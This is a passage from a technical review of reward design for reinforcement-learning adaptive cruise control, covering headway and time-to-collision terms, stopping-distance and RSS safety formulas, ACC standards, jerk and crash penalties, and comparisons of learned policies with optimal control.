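The threshold does not solve the problem they describe. The headway falls below it only when the ego car exceeds the highest speed, which cannot happen when both cars travel at the same speed. If both travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 3 m, the headway is 0.1 s and the threshold is 0.088 s, so there is no penalty (own calculation). In effect, the term measures whether the ego car can slow to the lead car's speed in time, assuming the lead car does not brake.

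The penalty is also mild just before a crash. If the ego car travels at 30 m/s and the lead car at 25 m/s, the penalty reaches only −0.18 as the gap approaches zero, whereas the TTC penalty has no lower limit (own calculation). Liu and colleagues report a significantly lower collision risk in simulations based on recorded highway traffic. But this is weak evidence about emergency stops, because one of Liu's two data sets is the Interstate 80 recordings, where Zhu and colleagues found that every following car's acceleration stayed within ±3 m/s².

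### The gap needed when the lead car brakes fully

None of these rewards tests directly whether the ego car could stop if the lead car braked as hard as possible. The gap needed for that is the ego car's reaction distance plus its stopping distance, minus the lead car's stopping distance. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v stops in v² / (2b), so:

- gap needed = ego speed × delay + ego speed² / (2 × ego braking) − lead speed² / (2 × lead braking)

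Take two cars at 30 m/s, a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² and an ego car that responds after 0.2 s. This is the control delay in Lin and colleagues' detailed Prius simulation, and it matches earlier road tests of a Prius. The reaction distance is 6 m and the lead car stops in 56 m. The result depends on how hard the ego car can brake (own calculation):

- at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m after reacting, so it needs a gap of 6 m, or 0.2 s
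- at 3 m/s², it stops in 150 m after reacting, so it needs a gap of about 100 m, or 3.3 s

A target of 1 s gives a gap of 30 m, plus any standstill distance. This is five times the gap needed with the stronger braking, but less than a third of the gap needed with the weaker braking. With the weaker braking, even a policy that brakes as hard as it can after the delay hits the lead car about 3.3 s after the lead car starts braking, at a closing speed of about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h (own calculation). The policy could have avoided this crash only by keeping a longer gap beforehand, which its reward discourages.

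Dividing the formula by speed gives the headway needed when both cars start at the same speed v:

- headway needed = delay + (v / 2) × (1 / ego braking − 1 / lead braking)

If both cars can brake equally hard, the second term disappears and a constant headway protects the ego car at every speed. If the ego car's braking is weaker, the headway it needs grows with speed. With braking limits of 3 m/s² for the ego car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the required headway is 1.2 s at 10 m/s, 2.3 s at 20 m/s and 3.3 s at 30 m/s. If the standstill distance is ignored, a 1 s target is enough only below about 28 km/h (own calculation).

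The same formula shows how hard the ego car must be able to brake for a given headway to be enough. The figures below assume 30 m/s, a 0.2 s delay, a lead car braking at 8 m/s² and no standstill distance (own calculation).

| Time headway | Where it comes from | Gap | Ego braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Shortest setting under ISO 15622 | 24 m | 6.1 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | Lin and colleagues' target | 30 m | 5.6 m/s² |
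| 1.4 s | ARCH-COMP problem | 42 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Lower end of the range in which ISO requires a setting | 45 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| 2.2 s | Upper end of that range | 66 m | 3.9 m/s² |

A braking limit of 3 m/s² is not enough for any headway in the table. The standstill distance helps only a little. In the ARCH-COMP problem it raises the required distance to 52 m, but the car must still brake at 4.4 m/s² (own calculation).

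Lead cars rarely brake fully from motorway speed to a standstill. With a 1 s headway and a braking limit of 3 m/s², the ego car can avoid a collision if the lead car brakes to a stop at up to about 3.6 m/s² (own calculation). A policy can therefore never crash in ordinary traffic and still be certain to crash in an emergency.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give a more general version of the stopping-distance formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of rules for deciding whether a self-driving car has taken reasonable care. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

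RSS allows for an ego car that is still accelerating when the lead car brakes. If it accelerates at up to a during the response time ρ, its speed rises from v to at most v + a × ρ before it brakes. The minimum safe gap is:

- v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / (2 × ego braking) − lead speed² / (2 × lead braking)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. In the example above, acceleration at 2 m/s² during the delay raises it from 6 to 7.6 m if both cars can brake equally hard, and from 100 to 104 m if the ego car can brake at only 3 m/s² (own calculation).

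The formula compares where the cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the ego car brakes less hard than the lead car. Under that assumption, the lead car slows faster once their speeds are equal, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. If the ego car brakes harder, the gap can be smallest before they stop. Suppose both cars start at 30 m/s, the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², and the ego car brakes at 9 m/s² after a delay of 1 s without accelerating first. The formula gives a minimum gap of 5 m, but the gap shrinks by 9 m before it opens again (own calculation). For a policy with full braking, such as that of Hart and colleagues, the check therefore needs to cover the whole manoeuvre, not just the stopping points.

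RSS allows the gap to fall below the minimum, provided the ego car then responds correctly. The car may continue for the response time, with its acceleration at or below the agreed limit. It must then brake at no less than the agreed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car ahead, because each dangerous period ends without a collision and the next one begins from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed that no collisions occur in the same-lane case, using KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

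If the lead car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s², RSS classes a 1 s headway at motorway speed as dangerous for a policy that can brake at no more than 3 m/s². The policy would have to keep braking until the gap was about three times as long.

The guarantee also depends on the values a designer chooses. If the lead car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies. Assuming extremely strong lead braking avoids this problem but makes driving very cautious, because the ego car must leave room to stop almost as if the lead car were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what each driver may assume about others.

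The emergency-braking rule in Zhu and colleagues' model shows how large the difference can be. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the car brakes when the gap is less than one second of travel plus its own stopping distance at 3 m/s². The rule leaves out the distance the lead car needs to stop. At 30 m/s the threshold is 180 m, or 6 s, and a car at the reward's target headway of 1.26 s would trigger the rule at any speed above about 1.6 m/s (own calculation). This is hard to reconcile with the headways of 1 to 2 s that Zhu and colleagues report, so the rule may have worked differently in practice.

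### Headway and braking limits in standards and regulations

ISO 15622 permits the benchmark targets of 1 and 1.4 s, but it also requires a setting in a range that lies above both. The standard does not present these headways as protection against a full emergency stop. It intends ACC for free-flowing traffic, which it defines as excluding emergency braking, and for congested traffic if the system can operate down to a standstill. Such a system attempts to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, but only "within its limited deceleration capabilities", which the owner's manual must state.

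*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* gives the ISO deceleration limit as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. The standard also limits how quickly braking may build up. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) puts this limit at an average of 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s and 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s.

At 30 m/s, a car that reaches its braking limit of 3.5 m/s² instantly after a 0.2 s delay needs a gap of about 78 m to avoid hitting a lead car braking at 8 m/s². If its braking builds up at 2.5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 s to reach the limit and needs a gap of about 99 m, or 3.3 s (own calculation). The benchmark's common limit of 3 m/s² is close to what a real ACC system may do at motorway speed, while a policy that can brake at 8 or 9 m/s² can brake harder than the standard allows for ACC.

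*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) also found, from measurements of commercial cars, that ACC systems limit braking to less than the brakes can deliver, especially at high speed. The study describes a real incident in which two cars slowed from about 55 mph to a standstill in 10 s. Their braking peaked at about 5 m/s², almost double the limit seen in the ACC data, and the researchers question whether an ACC system with that limit could have stopped safely.

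United Nations rules for driver assistance give even less numerical guidance. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that control both steering and speed while the driver stays engaged, and it requires them to help the driver follow national headway rules. In cars and light vans, a system meets this requirement if it displays the headway setting continuously or, when first activated on a trip, tells the driver that the setting is below 2 s. Deceleration must stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic unless safety requires more, but the regulation sets no figure. It also requires a separate automatic emergency braking system that the driver-assistance system must not suppress, a backup that simulated cruise controllers usually lack.

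The rules are stricter when the system does the driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads at up to 130 km/h. It treats a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, and then allows the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre.

The earlier version of this regulation, which applied up to 60 km/h, also set a minimum following distance. According to a copy on the legal research site Lexploria, this distance is the car's speed times a minimum time gap, which rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. The rise agrees with the stopping-distance calculation, in which a car with weaker brakes than the car ahead needs a longer time headway at higher speeds. At 60 km/h the minimum distance is 26.7 m. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car at 5 m/s², the automated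 car can take almost a second to react and still stop in time (own calculation).

But the time gaps do not seem to come from such a calculation. Korea's expert told a UN working group in February 2021 that traffic rules governed the time gaps, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The reference decelerations came from Regulation No. 13-H, which covers car brakes.

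### When headway and time to collision disagree

Time headway and TTC divide the same gap by different speeds, so they are related:

- TTC = headway × ego speed / closing speed

Time headway and time to collision (TTC) are equal only when the lead car is stationary. TTC does not detect tailgating at similar speeds, while headway can fail to detect a fast approach. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s, 90 m behind a lead car travelling at 5 m/s. The headway is a comfortable 3 s, but the TTC is only 3.6 s. Even if the lead car keeps its speed, the ego car must brake at 3.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, so a braking limit of 3 m/s² is too low (own calculation).

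Zhu and colleagues' reward includes both time headway and time to collision (TTC), and it handles tailgating and fast approaches sensibly. When the ego car tailgates, the headway reward is almost zero, and when it approaches the lead car quickly, the TTC penalty outweighs the small headway reward. But neither measure accounts for how hard either car can brake.

Suppose again that two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a 1 s headway, and the ego car can brake at no more than 3 m/s². Their closing speed is zero, so there is no TTC penalty, and the headway earns 87 per cent of the maximum reward. If the lead car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car responds fully after 0.2 s, the TTC drops below 7 s about 0.7 s after the lead car starts braking, and below 2 s about 1.2 s after that (own calculation). The TTC penalty therefore starts when the crash is already unavoidable. The policy can learn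 from this penalty to keep a longer headway only if lead cars brake this hard during training.

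## Smoothness penalties, crash penalties and how they are weighed

A reward for headway alone would produce a rough ride, so designers add a penalty for rough driving and usually another for danger or a crash. Because the reward is a single number, they also have to decide how much weight to give jerk relative to spacing, and braking relative to a crash.

### Penalties on jerk and effort

Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, trained policies that follow a car along a city street and obey its traffic lights. Their jerk penalty and two earlier ones differ mainly in shape. For a jerk of j m/s³, the penalties per step are:

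- Lin and colleagues: |j| / 50, with a weight of 1/3
- Hart and colleagues: (j / 2)², with a weight of 0.004
- Kumar and colleagues: (|j| / 150)^¼, with a weight of 2

The 50 and the 150 are the largest jerks that the two simulations allow, reached by going from the hardest braking to the strongest acceleration in one step. Kumar's 150 is three times as high mainly because the steps last 0.04 s instead of 0.1 s. The 2 in the squared form is a comfort threshold. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* reuses the fourth-root form for motorway driving.

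These papers offer fairly little evidence that jerk measures comfort. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by de Winkel and co-workers, which they say found a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality. Hart and colleagues argue for a comfort limit without measuring it. They take 2 m/s² as a comfortable acceleration and set the limit at reaching it from zero in one second, which is an average jerk of 2 m/s³. Later they treat ±1.5 m/s³ as the comfortable range. If discomfort rises in proportion to jerk, the linear penalty fits it best and the fourth-root penalty fits it poorly.

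Many rewards also penalise effort, meaning the size of the command itself. Lin and colleagues divide the command by 3 m/s² and use the result as a rough proxy for energy use. Kumar and colleagues take the square root of the command as a share of its limit, with separate limits for accelerating and braking. At 1 m/s², the penalty per step is 0.21 for accelerating and 0.15 for braking (own calculation). The lower penalty for braking reflects that human drivers brake harder than they accelerate.

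The two-state benchmark in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* has an effort term but no jerk term. The reward per step is 10 × (1 − |u|), where u ranges from −1 to 1 and corresponds to accelerations from −100 to 100 m/s². The formula depends only on the current command, although the paper describes it as encouraging small changes of action. A policy that switched between 10 and −10 m/s² at every step would still earn 90% of the maximum reward, despite producing a jerk of 200 m/s³ (own calculation).

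Lin's cost function shows how the terms add up. Take a spacing error of 5 m, a command of 2 m/s² and a car that is not yet accelerating. The lag of 0.1 s then gives an initial jerk of 20 m/s³, and the three terms are (own calculation):

- spacing error: 5 / 15 = 0.33
- command: 2 / 3 = 0.67
- jerk: 20 / 50 = 0.40

A third of their sum is about 0.47, which is the penalty for accelerating. The penalty for coasting in the same step would be only 0.11, so accelerating adds 0.36 now and is worthwhile only if it reduces the spacing error later.

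Lin and colleagues gave the three terms equal weights "without a specific purpose". This does not make the terms equally important, because their scales matter just as much as their weights. A commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² is penalised as much as a 5 m deviation from the desired gap, and a jerk of 1 m/s³ as much as a 0.3 m deviation (own calculation). Dividing the spacing error by 30 m instead of 15 m would halve its penalty with the same weights.

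The function has no crash term, so contact itself adds no penalty. In the earlier example of a car touching the lead car at 10 m/s, the spacing error adds a penalty of 0.27 per step, while braking at the limit of 3 m/s² adds 0.33 for the command alone (own calculation). Braking usually still gives a lower total penalty, because it is brief and the spacing error lasts until the gap reopens.

### How the shape of a penalty treats hard braking

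The table gives the weighted jerk penalty for one step under each formula (own calculation). The papers differ in step length and in their other reward terms, so only the penalty's growth within a column is comparable between them.

| Jerk | Straight line (Lin and colleagues) | Squared (Hart and colleagues) | Fourth root (Kumar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s³ | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.68 |
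| 10 m/s³ | 0.067 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 40 m/s³ | 0.27 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

Raising the jerk from 2 to 40 m/s³ multiplies the penalty by 20 in the first column, by 400 in the second and by about 2 in the third. The fourth-root penalty reaches 56 per cent of its maximum at a tenth of the maximum jerk, and 34 per cent at 2 m/s³, which Hart and colleagues consider comfortable.

The shape of the penalty also determines whether a policy should spread a change in acceleration over time. Compared with making the change in one step, spreading it evenly over ten incurs the same total penalty under the straight-line form, a tenth as much under the squared form and 5.6 times as much under the fourth root (own calculation). The fourth root therefore favours an abrupt change followed by steady acceleration, which suits an emergency but is odd for a comfort term. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless report less jerk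 than in the human driving they compare with. This is probably because zero jerk incurs by far the smallest penalty, so the policy does better by keeping its acceleration constant most of the time.

Squared penalties have the opposite weakness. Going from no braking to 8 m/s² in 0.2 s is a jerk of 40 m/s³. The squared form gives 400 for each 0.1 s step, or 800 for the manoeuvre, before weighting. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 80, more than the 50-point crash penalty that Kumar and colleagues use. This example combines two papers and is only an illustration. With the weight of 0.004 that Hart and colleagues chose, the penalty is 3.2.

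Raising the weight to 0.1 would cause the same problem in Hart's reward. The safety penalty is at most 1 per step, and the reward for ideal spacing is at most 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, these add up to at most 20 and 10 over an endless run. A braking penalty of 80 could therefore never be offset, while a penalty of 3.2 would be offset within about half a second if the safety penalty is 0.7 per step (own calculation). Hart and colleagues found their weights by experiment and planned to optimise them later.

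Even with the weight of 0.1, a policy can build up the same braking over 0.4 s instead of braking fast or crashing. This incurs a penalty of 40, less than the 50 points for a crash, and uses about 3 m more road at a closing speed of 30 m/s (own calculation). If the crash penalty were the only other consideration, crashing would score better only where those 3 m determine whether the car can avoid a collision. More generally, a heavy jerk penalty makes a policy start braking too gently.

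### Penalties for danger and for crashing

A crash penalty alone gives no warning. The policy receives it at the moment of impact and has to learn from many crashes which earlier commands were to blame. TTC terms supply an earlier signal. Kumar and colleagues apply theirs when the TTC is below 4 s:

- TTC term = (TTC / 4)² − 1

Kumar's term falls from 0 at a TTC of 4 s to −1 at impact, and its weight is 1.5. Zhu and colleagues' term, log(TTC/7), is unbounded and falls much more in the last second. As TTC drops from 0.5 s to 0.1 s, Zhu's term falls from −2.6 to −4.2, while Kumar's falls only from −0.98 to −1.00 (own calculation).

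A bounded term makes learning more stable, as Hart and colleagues found with their safety term. But the term hardly changes near an impact, so a separate crash penalty has to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

TTC also doesn't measure how hard the car must brake. If the lead car keeps its speed, a car closing at speed c needs a deceleration of at least c / (2 × TTC) to avoid a crash. With a TTC of 2 s, that is 0.5 m/s² when closing at 2 m/s and 5 m/s² when closing at 20 m/s, but Kumar's term gives both cases the same penalty.

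Hart and colleagues penalize the required deceleration directly, starting when it exceeds 2 m/s². The penalty levels off at a value of 1. In the example, it is zero for the slow approach and 0.71 for the fast one (own calculation). Their printed formula, the closing speed squared divided by the gap, gives twice the true minimum deceleration, so the penalty actually starts when the required deceleration is 1 m/s², which errs on the side of caution. Like TTC, the term does not detect tailgating at equal speeds.

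Crash penalties vary enormously:

- 10 points in Wen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*
- 50 points in Kumar and colleagues, or possibly 2,500, because their parameter list also gives the crash term a weight of 50
- 2,000 points in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, which also deducts 800 points if the car drifts more than 200 m behind

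These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the rewards that a policy can earn or lose in an ordinary step. Kumar and colleagues chose a crash penalty of 50 after trying several values, reasoning that their other reward terms all lie between −1 and 1. But their TTC term can subtract 1.5 per step at 25 steps per second, so the crash penalty equals the TTC penalty for only about 1.3 s of driving at a very low TTC (own calculation).

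Most designers also end the episode at a crash, which removes all later rewards. This discourages crashing when those rewards would have been positive. In the two-state benchmark, for example, every ordinary step earns between 0 and 10 points, so a policy that crashes loses the points it would have earned later and also receives the crash penalty. If the reward consists entirely of penalties, a policy can crash to avoid further penalties.

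Discounting reduces the weight of both the crash penalty and future rewards, and shorter time steps make this happen faster. With a factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in 6.9 s at ten steps per second, but in 2.8 s at Kumar's 25 steps per second. With Hart's factor of 0.95 and ten steps per second, it takes 1.4 s (own calculation). Training with such a short horizon does little to teach a policy to avoid a danger five seconds away, unless a TTC or braking term already penalises the approach.

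### When a crash becomes cheaper than braking

Suppose that a car will crash in k steps unless it brakes. Let C be the crash penalty, γ the discount factor and B the extra penalty for braking during those k steps. Let V be the reward that the policy collects afterwards if the car survives. B and V both include discounting. If a crash ends the episode, crashing gives the higher total when:

- B > γᵏ × C + V

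Positive rewards for ordinary driving make V positive and survival more attractive, but if ordinary driving earns only penalties, V is negative and can cancel the crash penalty.

In the two-state benchmark, crashing never scores higher than avoiding the crash. A demanding case is a gap of 100 m and a closing speed of 141 m/s, almost the highest speed from which the car can still recover. Without braking, the car crashes after about 7 steps. Full braking loses at most 10 points per step, so B is about 68. The crash penalty, discounted over 7 steps, is about 1,860. After 14 steps of braking, the car can hold its gap with a command of zero and earn 10 points per step, which makes V about 870 in a long episode. Braking therefore scores more than 2,600 points higher than crashing (own calculation).

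A policy that avoids a crash by braking far too long and drifting beyond 200 m loses 800 points instead of the 2,000 for crashing. Discounting could make crashing the smaller loss only if the crash came at least 92 steps after the drift (own calculation), which cannot happen when the crash is imminent.

Wen and colleagues provide a case in which crashing does pay. Their controller follows one human driver and leads another, and one of their comparison policies considers only its own driving, with two hand-set weights of 0.5. Leaving out a small term for changes of acceleration, its penalty per step is:

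- 0.02 × spacing error² + 0.04 × speed difference² + 0.5 × acceleration²

The policy can brake at up to 3 m/s², and braking at that limit carries a penalty of 4.5 points per step. The penalty for three steps of full braking (0.3 s) is therefore larger than the 10-point penalty for a crash. So is the penalty for following with a steady spacing error of 2.6 m for 15 s (own calculation).

Suppose a car is travelling at 16 m/s, 6.5 m behind a lead car at 10 m/s. If it brakes fully for 2 s, it avoids a collision by 0.5 m and receives about 214 penalty points, with more to follow because the gap is still far too short. If it keeps the same speed, it crashes after 1.1 s and receives about 112 points, including the crash penalty (own calculation, before discounting, which does not change the order). Much of the difference arises because the crash ends the episode early.

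The trained policy did not crash in Wen and colleagues' main test, which used recorded traffic. The TTC between the controlled car and the car ahead never fell below 3 s. But a test on ordinary traffic cannot show what a policy would do in a situation where a collision would earn it more reward than avoiding one.

Kumar and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. A car that brakes just hard enough to avoid a collision takes twice as long to match the lead car's speed as an unbraked car takes to hit it, so it collects low-TTC penalties for about twice as long. A separate rule applies full braking whenever the gap is too short, so the policy itself does not have to resolve this problem.

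The calculation changes when an emergency is only a possibility. Suppose that in each step the lead car has a probability p of braking so hard that a car at the target gap will crash, while a car further back will not. Keeping the longer gap pays when:

- p × (C + V) > spacing reward lost per step

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* includes a target time gap of 1 s, or a gap of 27 m at 25 m/s. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car responds at once with its maximum of 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 39 m to avoid a crash. Keeping 39 m loses about 0.10 points of spacing reward per step, while a crash would lose 50 points plus roughly 140 points of future spacing reward. The longer gap therefore increases total reward only if such emergencies occur more often than once in about 1,900 steps, or every three minutes at ten steps per second. With the alternative crash penalty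 of 2,500, the threshold is once every 45 minutes or so (own calculation).

Real emergencies of this kind are far rarer, so the short gap maximizes this reward. A larger crash penalty would move the break-even point, but it would have to be enormous to match real frequencies, and its effect would depend on events that almost never occur in training. In the simulated part of Kumar and colleagues' training data, the lead car never brakes harder than 2 m/s².

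### Alternatives to one weighted sum

Constrained learning replaces the price of a crash with a limit. The policy maximises its reward on condition that the expected number of crashes per episode stays at or below some value d. A common way to solve this is to maximise:

- reward − λ × (crashes − d)

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's crash rate exceeds the limit and falls while the rate is below it. The objective is still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight. The designer sets the limit by choosing an acceptable crash rate, which is easier to discuss than a crash penalty in points.

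Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, call such limits soft constraints and warn that they can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. One reason is that the limit applies to an average. If d is one crash per thousand episodes, a policy that always crashes in one kind of emergency meets the limit if that emergency occurs in fewer than one episode in a thousand. If training contains no emergencies, λ falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

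Hard constraints instead rule out individual actions that break a safety condition. Yan and colleagues build this restriction into the Q-learning update. In their tests, this method performed better than added penalties or a multiplier. It covers highway decisions in general, so the result may not apply to continuous control of acceleration.

Yan's own system uses a reward machine, which is a small set of stages with rules for moving between them and a separate reward for each move. A cruise controller could penalize jerk in a stage for ordinary following and drop the penalty in a second stage for emergencies. This would avoid the conflict between smoothness and hard braking, but the designer would have to define exactly when an emergency begins.

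Wen and colleagues object to hand-set weights for two reasons. The objectives have different units and scales, which makes the choice slow and difficult, and fixed weights produce a policy for only one set of preferences. They learn the weights from comparisons between pairs of simulated drives. If R₁ and R₂ list the total reward that two drives earned on each objective, and w lists the weights, the assumed probability that an expert prefers the first drive is:

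- exp(w · R₁) / (exp(w · R₁) + exp(w · R₂))

After each batch of comparisons, the algorithm updates its estimate of w so that the preferred drives score higher. Training then continues with the new weights.

The experiment uses a rule instead of a human judge to select whichever drive has an average time gap closer to 1.5 s. The learned weights therefore reflect that rule and contain no direct judgement about comfort or danger. The 10-point crash penalty is not one of these weights, so the method cannot correct it.

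Fully multi-objective learning would produce a set of policies, each of which could improve on one objective only by getting worse on another. A designer or driver could then choose among them after seeing the results. Wen and colleagues take a step in this direction by feeding the weights to the policy as inputs, but their training settles on one combination. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* gets closer, and more simply, by giving its policy the target time gap as an input. One network can then follow closely or leave more room without retraining, but the relative weights of jerk, TTC and spacing stay fixed.

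*Training Drift Counteraction Optimal Control Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the weights with upper and lower limits for time headway, speed and acceleration, plus a minimum distance. It looks for the policy that stays within all of these limits for as long as possible. Each step has a penalty of 1 if the car breaks a limit and 0 otherwise.

This kind of cost is hard to learn from because a car just inside a limit receives the same zero cost as one in the middle of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore begin with a cost that rises as the headway approaches a limit, and phase it out over the first five episodes so it guides early learning without changing the final objective. They report that the resulting policy outperformed a rule-based driver model in simulation.

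Discounting changes this objective slightly. If the episode ends at the first violation, the policy minimises the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps survived, which gives early violations more weight. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always lasts 100 steps scores better than one that lasts 10 or 250 steps with equal probability, although the second lasts 130 steps on average (own calculation). Giving early violations more weight is probably an improvement for a safety objective.

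Limits are easier to explain than weights, but this formulation penalizes all violations equally, so falling slightly too far behind incurs the same penalty as getting dangerously close. Within the limits there is no reward for a smooth ride, so the policy may use the whole permitted range of acceleration. The acceleration limits are meant for comfort and fuel economy, but they also apply in an emergency. The state contains only the distance and the ego car's speed, so the system doesn't have to measure the lead car's speed, but it also has no information about how quickly the gap is closing.

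### Telling a trade-off from a failure to learn

A trained policy's crashes or rough driving reflect a conflict between safety and comfort only if no other policy could do better on one without doing worse on the other. If some policy does better on both under the same conditions, the training has failed, and changing the penalty weights may not help.

The two-state benchmark is the clearest case of failure to learn. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* reports five controllers trained with the same reward but different random seeds, the numbers that start the training process. They crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 test runs each. If crashing were the price of gentle commands, the controllers that crashed more should have earned as much reward or more. They earned less, without exception:

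| Runs with a crash | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| 12.2% | 3,183 |
| 22.1% | 2,499 |
| 25.6% | 2,440 |
| 29.8% | 2,091 |
| 33.4% | 1,957 |

The best and worst controllers differ in reward by about 5,800 points per additional crash (own calculation). That is roughly the 2,000-point crash penalty plus the reward for the rest of a successful run. The calculation above shows that a controller never gains by crashing under this reward, and a later repair confirmed this by removing every crash and raising the reward of all five controllers.

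The same paper also tested what happens without a competing objective. The researchers continued training a conventional neural network, first trained on the original reward, with a reward based only on the smallest distance reached so far, with no term for effort or smoothness. A tenth of the episodes started just inside the boundary of recoverable states, to expose the network to difficult cases. After 200,000 further steps in each of five runs, every saved version still crashed from some starts near that boundary. A trade-off between objectives cannot explain these crashes, though longer training or a different algorithm might have removed them.

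Short headways and smooth driving probably do conflict. Hart and colleagues trained three policies with the same weights but target time gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 s. The policy with the shortest gap accelerated and braked harder than the one with the longest. This agrees with simple mechanics, because a car that follows closely has less room to smooth out the lead car's movements. But the researchers trained only one policy per setting and describe their training as quite unstable, so some of the difference could be chance. Training with several seeds per setting would separate the effect of the time gap from chance.

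*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* uses one trained network throughout. With 60 per cent of the simulated cars set to a target gap of 1 s, the road could carry 1,773 vehicles per hour, but this fell to 1,508 when the target for the same share of cars was 2 s. Only the target gap changed, so differences between training runs cannot explain the loss of capacity.

Comparisons between algorithms are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues used the same reward to train DDPG and soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour during training. Both handled the critical test situations, but DDPG drove more smoothly. Since the reward was identical, the difference must come from how the algorithms learn. There could still be a trade-off if soft actor-critic gained something in return, such as closer following. Checking this would require comparing every reward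 term.

An improvement that has no drawback on one set of recordings may have one on another. Wen and colleagues found that including the following driver in the reward made that driver safer without reducing the controlled car's safety in their main test. On recordings from another road, however, the controlled car spent 1.8 instead of 0.8 per cent of the time below a TTC of 3 s.

The most reliable reference is the best achievable value of the objective, because any shortfall from it is a failure to learn or represent the right policy. Lin and colleagues' policy came close to their whole-episode optimum in the conditions it was trained for, so most of its remaining jerk was needed for good spacing under their weights. We can't use the same comparison to tell whether a crash is due to the objective or to a failure to learn or represent the right policy, because the optimum is also calculated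 without accounting for crashes.

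## How trained policies compare with optimal control and human drivers

Lin and colleagues measured how far a trained policy falls short of the best achievable cost. They trained their DDPG policy three times, because each run settled on a slightly different policy, and reported results for the one with the lowest cost in testing. For reference, they used an optimiser that planned each episode as a whole. They also ran MPC with the same vehicle model and cost function.

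### Close to the optimum on familiar starts

In the first test, the ego car started 5 m too far back, and the lead car was 5 m/s faster. The horizon is how far ahead MPC plans at each step.

| Controller | Cost above the best plan | Computing time for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 2.6% | 0.7 s |
| MPC, 2.5 s horizon | 1,413% | 99 s |
| MPC, 2.7 s horizon | 1,370% | 70 s |
| MPC, 2.8 s horizon | 2.2% | 66 s |
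| MPC, 3 s horizon | 1.4% | 76 s |
| MPC, 5 s horizon | about 0% | 182 s |

The learned policy did about as well as MPC with a 2.8 s horizon, in about a hundredth of the computing time. Lin and colleagues suspect that MPC fails suddenly at horizons below 2.8 s because the cost function is close to an absolute value, since the change was more gradual with squared penalties.

A short calculation supports them. Gaining 1 m/s of speed adds about 1.1 to the command penalty. It also shrinks the spacing error by 1 m at once, because the desired gap grows with speed, and by another metre every second after that. Over a plan of H seconds, this saves 0.22 × (H + H²/2), which exceeds 1.1 only if H is longer than about 2.3 s. The lag and the jerk penalty push the threshold a little higher. With a shorter plan, not accelerating gives the lowest total penalty. Coasting for 20 s while the lead car pulls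 away would give a total penalty roughly 15 times that of the best plan, which is about what MPC scored with the short horizons (own calculation).

To avoid relying on a single starting state, Lin and colleagues repeated the test from 75 states within the training range. The learned policy's average cost was 5.8 per cent above the optimum, while that of MPC with a 5 s horizon was within 0.1 per cent of it.

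Lin and colleagues then simulated cut-ins with another 75 starts, in which the ego car was 10 to 20 m too close. The policy had trained only on errors of up to 5 m. Its average cost rose to 17.2 per cent above the optimum, and the gap grew as the starts moved further from the training range. MPC again matched the optimum, because it calculates a new plan from the car's current state. They compare the policy to a curve fitted to data, which becomes less accurate outside the range of the data.

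Neither percentage says anything about crashes, because this simulation doesn't track the ego car's speed and so has no gap to check.

### When the vehicle model is wrong

Real cars differ from the simple model that both controllers used. Lin and colleagues first added a delay between command and response and averaged each controller's cost over the 75 starts. The costs were similar with delays of 0.1 s, typical of electric cars, and 0.2 s, typical of petrol and hybrid cars. With a delay of 0.4 s, typical of trucks with combustion engines, MPC kept oscillating around the desired gap, and its cost rose far above that of the learned policy, which settled without steady-state error.

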